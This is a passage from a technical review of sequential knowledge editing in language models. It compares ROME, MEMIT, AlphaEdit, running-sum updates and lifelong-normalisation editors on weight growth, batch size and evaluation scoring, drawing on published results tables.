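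### What the correction leaves unsolved

*Rebuilding ROME* also tested the corrected versions on 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, scored by probability comparison.

| GPT-J, 5,000 sequential edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| R-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| P-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

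R-ROME kept nearly all the facts, so the fault in the code had caused most of the forgetting in this test. But specificity was 59.5, compared with 80.6 when R-ROME made the same edits to fresh models. On neighbouring facts, where the old answer is still correct, its average lead over the new one shrank from 26 percentage points to 0.16. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli acknowledge that in long series of edits the weight changes keep growing and performance on other tasks still declines.

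Consistent keys can't guarantee a usable model either, since the corrected version failed almost completely in the stricter QAEdit test on Llama-3-8b.

Short tests are a poor guide to how many sequential edits a method can withstand. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by the 25th sequential edit, ROME had lost all its earlier edits and failed every specificity test in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT passed every test in GPT-J throughout the experiment. A single disabling edit near the start could explain ROME's result, and the experiment would have ended before MEMIT's slower decline became visible.

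### Weights that keep growing

MEMIT never had ROME's flaw, so its collapse needs another explanation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* that a feedback loop makes the edited weights grow faster and faster.

They analyse a simplified editor that replaces $C_0$ with the identity matrix, and track the norm of the edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Any matrix splits into a part that responds to a given key $k$ and a part that ignores it. An edit replaces only the first part, so the squared norm changes by exactly

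$$\|W_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|^2 = \frac{\|v_{new}\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

Here $v_{old}$ is the matrix's output for the key before the edit, and $v_{new}$ is the target output. The matrix's norm grows whenever $v_{new}$ is longer than $v_{old}$.

The search for the new value starts from the old one and adds a correction. Larger weights give longer old values, which the search tends to turn into still longer new ones, and writing those enlarges the weights again. The researchers found that the gap between the squared lengths of the new and old values grew roughly in proportion to the squared norm of the matrix. Growth of this kind is exponential. If each edit added 1% to the squared norm, for example, 400 edits would multiply it by about 54.

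The measured norms followed this pattern. When the researchers used MEMIT to write one fact at a time into Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the norm grew almost exponentially, and editing success fell as it grew. They also recorded the edited layer's output on 1,000 unrelated factual prompts. This output had shifted after 100 edits and was much further from its original range after 500, so later layers were receiving inputs unlike those they had received in training.

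To test whether the growth causes the collapse, they broke the loop with Norm-Anchor Scaling, which keeps the direction of each new value but rescales it to a fixed length, the typical one for new values in the unedited model. On CounterFact with Llama-3, rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from about 400 edits to about 1,500. AlphaEdit had collapsed at about 4,000 edits without rescaling, but lasted through all 20,877 with it.

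The gain doesn't seem to come from making each edit weaker. In 1,000 single edits, each to a fresh model, rescaling left MEMIT's efficacy unchanged and slightly raised its generalisation. For the quarter of facts whose values rescaling shortened most, efficacy fell by only 0.8 points and generalisation by 2.8.

Stopping the growth delays the collapse, which is good evidence that growth contributes to it. Growth can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT with rescaling still failed at 1,500 edits. The exact collapse points may not carry over to ordinary MEMIT, because all the sequential experiments used the simplified editor, which has no $C_0$ to protect directions the model already uses.

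*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* found the same link between growth and collapse in separate experiments that made 10,000 edits, one fact at a time. It tested a version of MEMIT that takes earlier edits into account, which keeps the total weight change smaller, according to a theorem in *BetaEdit* (2026). This version lasted until around 6,000 edits, when the model's weights suddenly grew and its editing scores and accuracy on sentiment classification fell sharply.

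Moderate growth in the norm is much less harmful. With the sequential method that matches a batch edit, the norm of the most affected layer in Qwen3-8B rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, and accuracy on sentiment classification stayed above 80% throughout. The paper's upper limits on growth assume that keys and residuals stay bounded, and the feedback loop would break that assumption.

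### Damage to the dominant directions

The norm measures how large the weights are but not which of the matrix's functions an edit has damaged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked at this with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

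Each part takes the input's component along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The parts with the largest singular values dominate.

In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, the researchers rebuilt the feed-forward matrices using only the parts with the largest singular values. When these parts made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model kept about 63% of its original performance on four language tasks.

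In another, they divided the parts into ten groups, each with a tenth of that total, and added random noise of the same overall size to one group at a time. Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the bottom three hardly mattered. This comparison probably exaggerates how fragile the dominant directions are, because a group of large singular values contains fewer parts, so each direction in it receives more of the noise.

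They then wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Scores on editing and language tasks held up in the early rounds, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones. AlphaEdit's directions rotated more slowly, but after 10,000 edits the best match between a dominant direction and any original one had a cosine similarity below 0.3, and the model had lost its general abilities.

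The timing leaves some doubt about cause and effect. The overall measure of similarity between the old and new dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. Small rotations could have done the early damage, but the drop could also be a result of the model's failure.

The researchers got stronger evidence by protecting the dominant directions, which they define as those making up the top 10% of the total. Their method, REVIVE, removes any part of each update that reads from or writes to these directions. The table shows MEMIT's results on Llama-3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits in rounds of 100.

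| Llama-3-8B | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |

After 3,000 edits with plain MEMIT, the model scored near zero on the language tasks. The editing methods that used REVIVE preserved an average of 86% of the model's original performance after 10,000 edits.

REVIVE also stopped most of the growth in the weights, although it sets no limit on their size. In one layer of GPT-J, plain MEMIT raised the weight norm from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and to 20,947 after 10,000. With REVIVE, the final norm was 163.

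The growth of a matrix's norm and the rotation of its dominant directions are hard to separate. After 2,000 edits, an edited matrix in GPT-J has 53 times its original norm, so nearly all of it consists of edits and its dominant directions can hardly be the original ones. Large weight changes would therefore produce the rotation by themselves. But damage to the dominant directions could also come first and distort the values that later edits write. Neither group's experiments show which starts the decline.

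Preventing collapse also doesn't prevent damage to neighbouring facts. After the full CounterFact series, Llama-3 with rescaled values had an efficacy of 98.0, but its specificity had fallen from 89.8 to 60.4. With REVIVE, MEMIT's specificity was 62.2 after 10,000 edits and 56.9 after 20,000.

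## Choosing between one large batch and a series of smaller ones

A user with 4,096 facts to write can make one update with all of them, four updates of 1,024 facts each, or 4,096 updates of one fact each. These options write the same facts but usually produce different weights.

The table uses two facts in the two-weight example, with keys (1, 1) and (1, 0) and a target of 1 for both. It compares writing them in one MEMIT update with writing them in two updates and keeping no record of the first.

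| | Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update | (0.273, 0.364) | 0.636 | 0.273 | 0.430 |
| Two updates | (0.289, 0.444) | 0.733 | 0.289 | 0.531 |

Splitting the batch wrote both facts more strongly and disturbed the existing keys more. The preservation penalty in each update covers only that update's change, and it grows with the square of the change. Four equal steps in one direction, each with a penalty of 1, have a total penalty of 4, but a single step four times as long has a penalty of 16. A series of updates without memory therefore tends to act like one update with a smaller $\lambda$.

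### 4,096 facts in Llama-3

*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* compared one large batch with series of smaller ones by writing 4,096 CounterFact facts into layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. The researchers used MEMIT and EMMET with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, and scored the edits by comparing probabilities. Neither editor took earlier batches into account. The single batch of 4,096 had the worst efficacy, generalisation and combined score, although specificity improved with batch size. Both editors performed best overall with batches of 1,024, and the researchers concluded that several medium-sized batches scale better than one very large one.

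In another test from the same paper, specificity fell as batches grew. Each batch went into a fresh model, so a larger batch also meant more edited facts. Only the comparison with a fixed total number of facts isolates the effect of splitting them into smaller batches.

The choice of $\lambda$ may explain much of the result. The researchers tuned it at a batch size of 1,024, which then came out best, and kept the same value for the other sizes. These are some of the MEMIT scores from their tuning:

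| $\lambda$ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| 500,000 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 50.4 |

The paper's text gives the chosen value as 5e-4, but 50,000 fits the scores. The full table also lists higher scores for $\lambda$ values of 1 and 10, but these scores are identical to the paper's single-edit scores for MEMIT and ROME and are probably a copying error.

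Doubling $\lambda$ from 50,000 to 100,000 lowered efficacy by about 10 points and raised specificity by 7. Going from four batches of 1,024 to one of 4,096 also lowered efficacy and raised specificity, as expected from the toy example. A smaller $\lambda$ might have restored the large batch's efficacy, so the experiment doesn't show that one large batch is inherently worse. The batch sizes near the optimum were also a factor of four apart, so the best size is uncertain.

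### Ten thousand facts, in batches of 1, 20 and 200

In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. They used three batch sizes and averaged the results over three orders of the facts. They counted an edit as a success only if the new answer was the model's top choice. To make the comparison fair, they gave every locate-then-edit method a record of the keys it had already edited.

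On CounterFact with Llama-3, single edits failed completely for AlphaEdit and for HSE, another editor designed to remember past keys. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity all fell to zero. With larger batches, both methods improved rapidly. EMMET's results on GPT-J show a similar trend without the total failure:

| EMMET on GPT-J, 10,000 facts | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalisation | zsRE specificity |
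|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 1 | 54.6 | 30.5 | 3.1 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 16.5 |
| Batches of 20 | 86.5 | 72.2 | 5.6 | 79.2 | 61.6 | 20.4 |
| Batches of 200 | 96.5 | 67.3 | 7.2 | 85.1 | 71.0 | 22.4 |

The specificity scores look very low partly because of the scoring rule, under which even unedited GPT-J scores only 14.3 on CounterFact and 27.0 on zsRE. Editing in batches of 200 still halved specificity on CounterFact.

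Larger batches sometimes reduced efficacy. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's zsRE efficacy fell from 64.3 with single edits to 55.2 in batches of 20 and 35.4 in batches of 200.

Part of the failure with single edits comes from using one regularisation strength for every fact. As in MetaKE, the quantity $\rho = k^TC_0^{-1}k$ determines how much of a fact's residual an update delivers. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT's usual $\lambda$ of 15,000 was too large for Llama-3, where many edits failed, and too small for GPT-J, where edits did severe damage. They then adjusted $\lambda$ for each fact so that $\rho$ equals 1.25, which delivers 56% of every residual. In the test with 10,000 single edits to GPT-J, this raised EMMET's efficacy from 54.6 to 77.5 and HSE's from 26.7 to 78.1. For AlphaEdit on Llama-3, it only delayed the collapse from about 2,000 edits to about 5,000.

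### Do the studies contradict each other?

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing ten facts at a time degrades a model more than editing one at a time. On Llama-3 with CounterFact, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 90.2 after single edits and 82.2 after batches of ten, while EMMET's was 64.0 and 62.9. But the single-edit test changed 4,000 facts and the batch test changed 5,000, in 500 updates of ten. The extra 1,000 facts could account for the lower efficacy.

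The three studies also differ in other ways that affect the result:

| | Total facts | Batch sizes | Layers edited in Llama-3 | Record of past edits | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* | 4,096 | 1 to 4,096 | 1 | none | tuned at 1,024 |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,000 | 1, 20, 200 | 4 to 8 | past keys | each method's usual value |
| Xu and colleagues | 4,000 or 5,000 | 1, 10 | three neighbouring layers for their own method | none in their own method | the same objective as MEMIT's |

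The first two studies are compatible, because going from single edits to batches of 200 can help even if going from batches of 1,024 to 4,096 hurts at a fixed $\lambda$. The third study does not compare batch sizes at a fixed total number of edits. Its AlphaEdit scores are also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results. AlphaEdit kept an efficacy of 90 after 4,000 edits made one at a time in one study, but collapsed at about 2,000 in the other. Differences in code or settings evidently matter as much as batch size here.

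### AlphaEdit: writing in unused directions

AlphaEdit's main idea is to confine each weight change to directions at right angles to all existing keys. A change in those directions, which mathematicians call a null space, leaves the outputs for existing keys exactly as they were. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors covering the directions in use, the matrix

$$P = I - UU^T$$

removes those directions from any key and keeps the rest. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any update of the form $\Delta P$ gives $\Delta P K_0 = 0$.

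For one batch, AlphaEdit's update is

$$\Delta = RK^TP\,(KK^TP + \mu I)^{-1}$$

This formula is the limiting case of MEMIT's formula that *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives, with a small term $\mu I$ added to keep the matrix invertible. Normally, $\mu$ is set to 10.

A real model has no completely unused directions, because the sampled keys far outnumber the dimensions of a key. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions with very small eigenvalues in $C_0$ as unused. Edits in those directions still affect existing knowledge slightly, and *BetaEdit* is designed to reduce this effect.

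The projection also limits which facts the editor can write. In the toy example, suppose AlphaEdit protects the first direction and leaves the second free, because the existing keys use the second less. It can then change only the second weight, which is enough to write the fact with key (1, 1) but not the one with key (1, 0), because the projection removes that key entirely. In a real model, most keys lie partly in protected directions, which is consistent with AlphaEdit's weaker results in large batches.

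For sequential edits, AlphaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$:

$$\Delta = rk^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + kk^TP + \mu I)^{-1}$$

The extra term penalises changes to the outputs for facts already written, just as $C_0$ does for existing knowledge in MEMIT. The editor can store the sum $K_pK_p^T$ instead of the individual keys, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of edits. MEMIT and EMMET can use the same kind of term. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, editors that used past keys generally remained reliable for thousands of single edits, while those without them failed after a few hundred.

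### Keeping two running sums

Keeping a record of past keys protects earlier facts, but the resulting weights still differ from those of one joint update. The sequential version of MEMIT described earlier removes this difference by measuring each residual in the current model. If earlier edits have changed the weights by $\Delta_j$, that residual is $r - \Delta_jk$, where $r = v - W_0k$ is the residual in the original model. In the formulation given in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, methods that only keep past keys leave out $\Delta_jk$ and add all of $r$ each time.

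The editor can also compute the joint solution from two running sums:

$$A_j = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^T, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^T$$

The procedure for each edited layer is:

1. Save the original matrix $W_0$. Start with $A = C_0$ and $B = 0$.
2. For each new fact, use the original model to find its key $k$ and target value $v$, and compute $r = v - W_0k$.
3. Add $kk^T$ to $A$ and $rk^T$ to $B$.
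4. Set the weights to $W_0 + BA^{-1}$.

For the two toy facts, $B$ is (1, 1) after the first and (2, 1) after the second, which gives the joint solution from the first table. For a batch, step 3 adds the products for all its facts before step 4. A sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped or ordered, so 10,000 facts give the same weights in one batch, in 50 batches of 200, or one at a time. With this rule, the user can therefore choose the batch size for convenience.

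That holds for exact arithmetic. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compares three ways of doing the computation on Qwen3-8B, with standard 32-bit numbers. These are the efficacy scores on CounterFact:

| | After 2,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| One joint update | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Running sums, weights recomputed from $W_0$ | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| New inverse each time, weights updated step by step | 96.9 | 88.2 |
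| Inverse and weights both updated step by step | 95.3 | 81.2 |

The fastest version is also the least accurate. It updates the previous inverse instead of computing a new one, and it took about nine hours to write 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B on an A6000, compared with 16 hours for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. Finding keys and values takes about eight hours of any such run, and inverting matrices for five layers adds around three seconds per update. Recomputing the weights less often, for example once per 100 facts, would make the inversion time negligible while keeping the accurate version.

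### How fast the weights can grow

The same paper derives upper limits on the norm of the edited matrix after $t$ single edits. It assumes that no key is longer than $C_k$ and no residual longer than $C_r$, and that the keys cover every direction to at least some degree, measured by a constant $\alpha$. With $\lambda_{min}$ as the smallest eigenvalue of $C_0$, the limits are:

| Record of past edits | Upper limit on the norm | Growth |
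|---|---|---|
| None | $\lVert W_0\rVert + \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{min}}}\,t$ | linear |
| Past keys | $\lVert W_0\rVert + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1 + \log t)$ | logarithmic |
| Both sums (the joint solution) | $\lVert W_0\rVert + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | constant |

Without memory, every update can be as large as the first, so the upper bound on their sum rises by the same amount with each edit. When the editor keeps past keys, $A$ grows with every edit and its inverse shrinks. The $s$-th update is then at most $C_rC_k/(s\alpha)$, so the sum after $t$ edits is at most $(C_rC_k/\alpha)(1 + \log t)$. In the joint solution, the matrices of residuals and keys each grow at most as $\sqrt{t}$, while $A^{-1}$ shrinks as $1/t$, so their product stays below a constant.

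The paper uses an example with a single weight to show that growth can be as fast as these limits allow. The existing key is 1, and every edit has a key of 1 and a residual of 1. Starting from a weight of zero, the three rules give:

| Edits | No memory | Past keys | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.49 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 1.00 |

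This is a worst case, because it writes the same fact repeatedly and keeps the residual at 1 even when the weight is already far too high. If an editor instead measured the residual as the distance to a fixed target, the residual would shrink. But in a real editor, the feedback loop described earlier can make the residuals grow.

The logarithmic and constant limits also apply only in the long run. The proof requires the edited keys to cover every direction, but Llama-3's keys have 14,336 dimensions, so 10,000 edited keys can't do that. In these experiments, the limits therefore describe a tendency but don't guarantee anything about the actual norm.

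A stable norm is not enough to keep a model working either. MOSE, the method Xu and colleagues propose, multiplies the matrix by a rotation instead of adding an update, so the norm stays the same however many edits the model receives. But a random rotation would also preserve the norm while scrambling every output, so MOSE chooses the rotation that best fits the new facts and the old outputs together. After 4,000 single edits to Llama-3, MOSE had an efficacy of 98.9 and a specificity of 89.7. In principle, a rotation can't hit every target exactly, because it changes the direction of a value but not its length.

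### Ten thousand single edits to Qwen3-8B

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports these scores on CounterFact for the joint solution computed one fact at a time, with MEMIT's objective and layers 4 to 8. The new answer had to be the model's top choice. SST tests sentiment classification and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | SST | MMLU | Norm, layer 4 | Norm, layer 5 |
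|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 | 170 | 177 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 84.0 | 72.5 | 193 | 183 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 70.5 | 212 | 189 |

Efficacy fell by 7.5 points. One joint update of the same 10,000 facts gives the same score, so the decline comes from the number of facts rather than the forgetting usually seen when edits are made in sequence. On zsRE, efficacy fell from 94.8 to 90.9 and generalisation from 89.1 to 84.5. Generalisation on CounterFact was low from the start, and a better sequential rule can't fix that.

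The norm of layer 4 rose by 25% between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, compared with 4% to 12% in the other four layers. It grew by 7 in the second thousand edits and by 3 in the last thousand, so the growth was slowing but hadn't stopped.

Exact equivalence also requires treating each layer independently, with its own keys and targets taken from the original model. In published MEMIT, each layer's keys depend on the edits to lower layers, so keys that the editor has already added to its sums go out of date.

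The researchers tested how much this matters by combining the running sums with MEMIT's ordinary multi-layer procedure. They tried finding each target in the original model and in the model as edited so far.

| Qwen3-8B, 10,000 facts | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch with MEMIT | 92.1 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 85.9 |
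| One at a time, targets from the original model | 89.7 | 48.2 | 88.8 | 83.7 |
| One at a time, targets from the edited model | 93.8 | 48.1 | 98.3 | 89.9 |

When the targets came from the original model, the sequential edits did slightly worse than one batch. When they came from the edited model, the sequential edits did better on zsRE and about as well on CounterFact, probably because each new target could be adjusted for the effects of earlier edits. Matching the batch result exactly is therefore not always the best goal, since the joint solution is optimal only for the targets used, and a series of updates can let the editor choose better ones.

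The rule also works with AlphaEdit's projection. After 10,000 single edits to Llama-3, this combination scored 92.5 for efficacy and 71.4 for generalisation on CounterFact. In the study by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit with only past keys scored zero after the same number of single edits. Five researchers worked on both papers, so the results are not independent, and no other group's results confirm them here.

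### Simulating an ideal editor

The idea of reproducing the joint solution is older than this work. *Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SimIE, which aims to let people use standard editors for long series of edits without redesigning them.

SimIE uses an ordinary editor, such as MEMIT, to compute an update $\bar\Delta$ for the new fact. The residual is the change this update would make to the fact's output, $\bar\Delta k$. SimIE then computes a different weight change that produces this residual while protecting earlier edits. The formula resembles the one for running sums, but $A$ contains the edited keys plus the identity matrix, without $C_0$. SimIE therefore has no term that protects the directions existing knowledge uses most.

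The theory behind SimIE depends on two assumptions. Guo and colleagues prove that if only one fails, the solution stays either close to optimal or stable against the disturbances from sequential editing. If both fail, there is a trade-off between the two properties.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* notes that the original experiments stopped at 1,000 edits and reports longer ones, with MEMIT as the base editor. On Llama-3 with CounterFact, SimIE had an efficacy of 98.8 after 300 single edits but zero after 6,000. On zsRE, it still scored 74.8 after 6,000. After the same number of edits, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT scored 96.4 on CounterFact and 97.7 on zsRE. Two likely reasons for the difference are the missing $C_0$ and errors that spread from layer to layer.

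### Lifelong normalisation

The longest series of edits come from methods that maintain running statistics about past edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach lifelong normalisation and studies it in several editors, including *UltraEdit* (2025).

UltraEdit doesn't search for a target value. For each edit, it records the vector $h$ entering the edited matrix and the gradient $g$ of the model's error with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient shows which way the output should move to make the new answer likelier. UltraEdit then normalises every entry of both vectors with the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all edits so far:

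$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h - m_h}{\sigma_h}, \qquad \tilde{g} = \frac{g - m_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the part of the gradient that all edits share, which would otherwise push the weights in the same direction again and again. Dividing by the standard deviation puts large and small entries on the same scale. The editor then computes a joint update for the current batch with a formula like MEMIT's:

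$$\Delta = VH^T(HH^T + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $H$ are the vectors $h$, and those of $V$ are the normalised gradients, reversed in sign and scaled. The update includes neither $C_0$ nor past keys. Apart from the weights themselves, it carries over only the running means and standard deviations from earlier edits.

More edits make these statistics more accurate, so early edits can help later ones. Ma and colleagues tested this by running the second half of a series both on its own and after the first half, and found that the later edits did better when the early ones had come first. Their method, StableEdit, therefore begins with a few warm-up edits. It also corrects for correlations between the entries of the gradient. Using medical facts for the warm-up instead of facts like those in the test changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average.

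They wrote 20,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3 in batches of 100:

| Llama-3-8B, 20,000 zsRE facts | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 |

AlphaEdit did reasonably well here but scored 6.4 for efficacy on another dataset, FEVER, and zero with Mistral-7B on all four datasets. UltraEdit and StableEdit worked in every combination. They were also much faster, at 0.07 and 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

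With 500,000 facts from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes in Wikidata, StableEdit scored 72.4 for efficacy and 66.9 for generalisation on Llama-3. Its specificity was 53.8, compared with 38.9 for the unedited model. Specificity would have stayed at 38.9 if answers to unrelated questions had not changed, so the edits changed many of those answers, even if they moved them towards the reference answers.

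On Mistral-7B, removing normalisation from StableEdit lowered efficacy from 78.9 to 39.1, generalisation from 72.6 to 38.2 and specificity from 47.4 to 41.6. These lower scores match those of the unedited model, so the editor had hardly changed it. Ma and colleagues call this a collapse, but it seems milder than that. Normalisation works partly by making the updates large enough to take effect.

The theory shows that each update has a bounded size and that updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular. This limits interference between edits, but the total change can still grow. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of $t$ perpendicular updates of equal size is $\sqrt{t}$ times as large as one update. This growth is slower than linear but faster than the logarithmic limit for past keys.

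Batch size still matters for these methods. Ma and colleagues used 100 facts per update throughout, and in their test with Llama-3, RLEdit, which also normalises this way, reached an efficacy of 91.1 on zsRE. In Liu and colleagues' test with 10,000 zsRE facts, RLEdit scored zero with single edits, 67.4 in batches of 20 and 52.8 in batches of 200. Editing one fact at a time may give too poor an estimate of the normalisation statistics, especially early on.

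*UltraEdit* extends the series to two million edits, a scale at which some competing methods could not be run. Because of the cost, it limits the stricter tests, which use another language model as judge, to zsRE, so they don't cover a model holding two million edits.

### Facts in hand, daily arrivals and later corrections

When all the facts are available at the start, a joint update is the natural first choice because it fits MEMIT's objective best and needs no record of earlier batches. $\lambda$ is best tuned at the full number of facts, since a value tuned on 1,000 may be too strict for 4,000. If efficacy is still too low, it is worth trying several batches of about 1,000 and checking how this affects specificity. AlphaEdit is less suitable for a very large batch.

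For facts that arrive daily, keeping running sums is the best-supported method up to 10,000 edits. The user can add each day's facts to the sums and recompute the weights once, always from $W_0$. For five layers of Llama-3-8B, $W_0$, $A$ and $B$ take up about 6 GB in total, however many facts the model holds. With an editor that only keeps past keys, saving up facts and writing them together is usually better. Even batches of 20 did far better than single edits in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. Lifelong normalisation is the only approach here with results for hundreds of thousands of facts.

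Corrections need more care, because a record that protects earlier edits also protects outdated ones. Suppose the toy model holds a fact with key (1, 1) and target 1, and the target later changes to −1. The table shows MEMIT's output for that key for each of three ways of making the correction.

| How the user makes the correction | Output (target −1) |
|---|---|
| Add it to the sums and leave the old fact in | 0 |
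| Make a new update without any memory | −0.309 |
| Remove the old fact from the sums, then add the new one | −0.556 |

In the first case, the old and new residuals cancel. In the third, the model has the same weights as if the old fact had never been there. The key stays the same, so $A$ doesn't change, and the user only has to replace the old residual in $B$:

$$B \leftarrow B + (r_{new} - r_{old})\,k^T$$

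This requires saving each fact's key and residual, which takes about 0.4 MB per fact for five layers of Llama-3, or 3.7 GB for 10,000 facts. The algebra is exact when the layers are independent, but *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* doesn't test repeated corrections. Users who expect to make many corrections should try the procedure on a small set first and check that the old answer doesn't come back when the prompt is paraphrased.

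## Testing the edited model for damage

An editor's scores depend on the dataset and the scoring rule as well as on the edits. To measure how much, Pohl and colleagues tested four editors on four datasets: CounterFact, zsRE, RippleEdits, and MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to combine up to four facts. They used GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, with 2,048 examples from each dataset.

Two of the four editors, MEMIT and LoRA, change weights. LoRA trains a small set of added weights on the new facts. The other two editors put facts in the prompt instead. One includes every fact in the batch, and the other retrieves only the four facts closest to the question.

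### The same edits under different rules

These are GPT-J's scores with 16 facts per batch, averaged over all of a dataset's test prompts, including those whose answers should stay the same. For "generated text", the model writes 20 tokens and the evaluator searches them for the right answer.

| GPT-J, batches of 16 | MEMIT | LoRA | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts in prompt | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
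| CounterFact, probability comparison | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.614 |
| CounterFact, greedy match | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.095 |
| CounterFact, generated text | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.200 |
| zsRE, greedy match | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.278 |
| zsRE, generated text | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.066 |
| MQuAKE, greedy match | 0.211 | 0.300 | 0.345 | 0.330 | 0.204 |
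| MQuAKE, generated text | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.050 |
| RippleEdits, greedy match | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.353 |
| RippleEdits, generated text | 0.475 | 0.537 | 0.478 | 0.500 | 0.543 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT is the best editor by probability comparison and the worst by greedy match. Its edits probably often make the new answer more likely than the old one without making it the model's most likely output. Someone who chose an editor by CounterFact's usual scores would pick MEMIT, even though both prompting methods produced the right text more often.

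In the last row, the unedited model beats all four editors because RippleEdits includes questions whose answers should not change, and the unedited model always gets these right. Averaging them with the questions whose answers should change can make doing nothing look like the best method, so it is better to score the two kinds separately.

Searching generated text for the answer works reasonably well if the text is short. Pohl and colleagues rated 200 outputs by hand, most of them chosen because an answer appeared late. At 24 tokens, the search agreed with the human ratings in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a language model used as a judge (Qwen2.5-32B) agreed in 90% to 96%. Beyond about 30 tokens, the search found more and more answers that appeared only by chance.

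### From one fact to 2,048

The next table uses each dataset's customary rule: probability comparison for CounterFact, greedy match for zsRE, and generated text for the other two.

| GPT-J | Facts per batch | MEMIT | LoRA | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts in prompt | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1 | 0.863 | 0.681 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.614 |
| | 64 | 0.860 | 0.646 | 0.767 | 0.793 | |
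| | 2,048 | 0.833 | 0.486 | 0.581 | 0.781 | |
| zsRE | 1 | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.278 |
| | 64 | 0.731 | 0.757 | 0.771 | 0.733 | |
| | 2,048 | 0.735 | 0.686 | 0.502 | 0.746 | |
| MQuAKE | 1 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.377 | 0.367 | 0.050 |
| | 64 | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.162 | |
| | 2,048 | 0.117 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.107 | |
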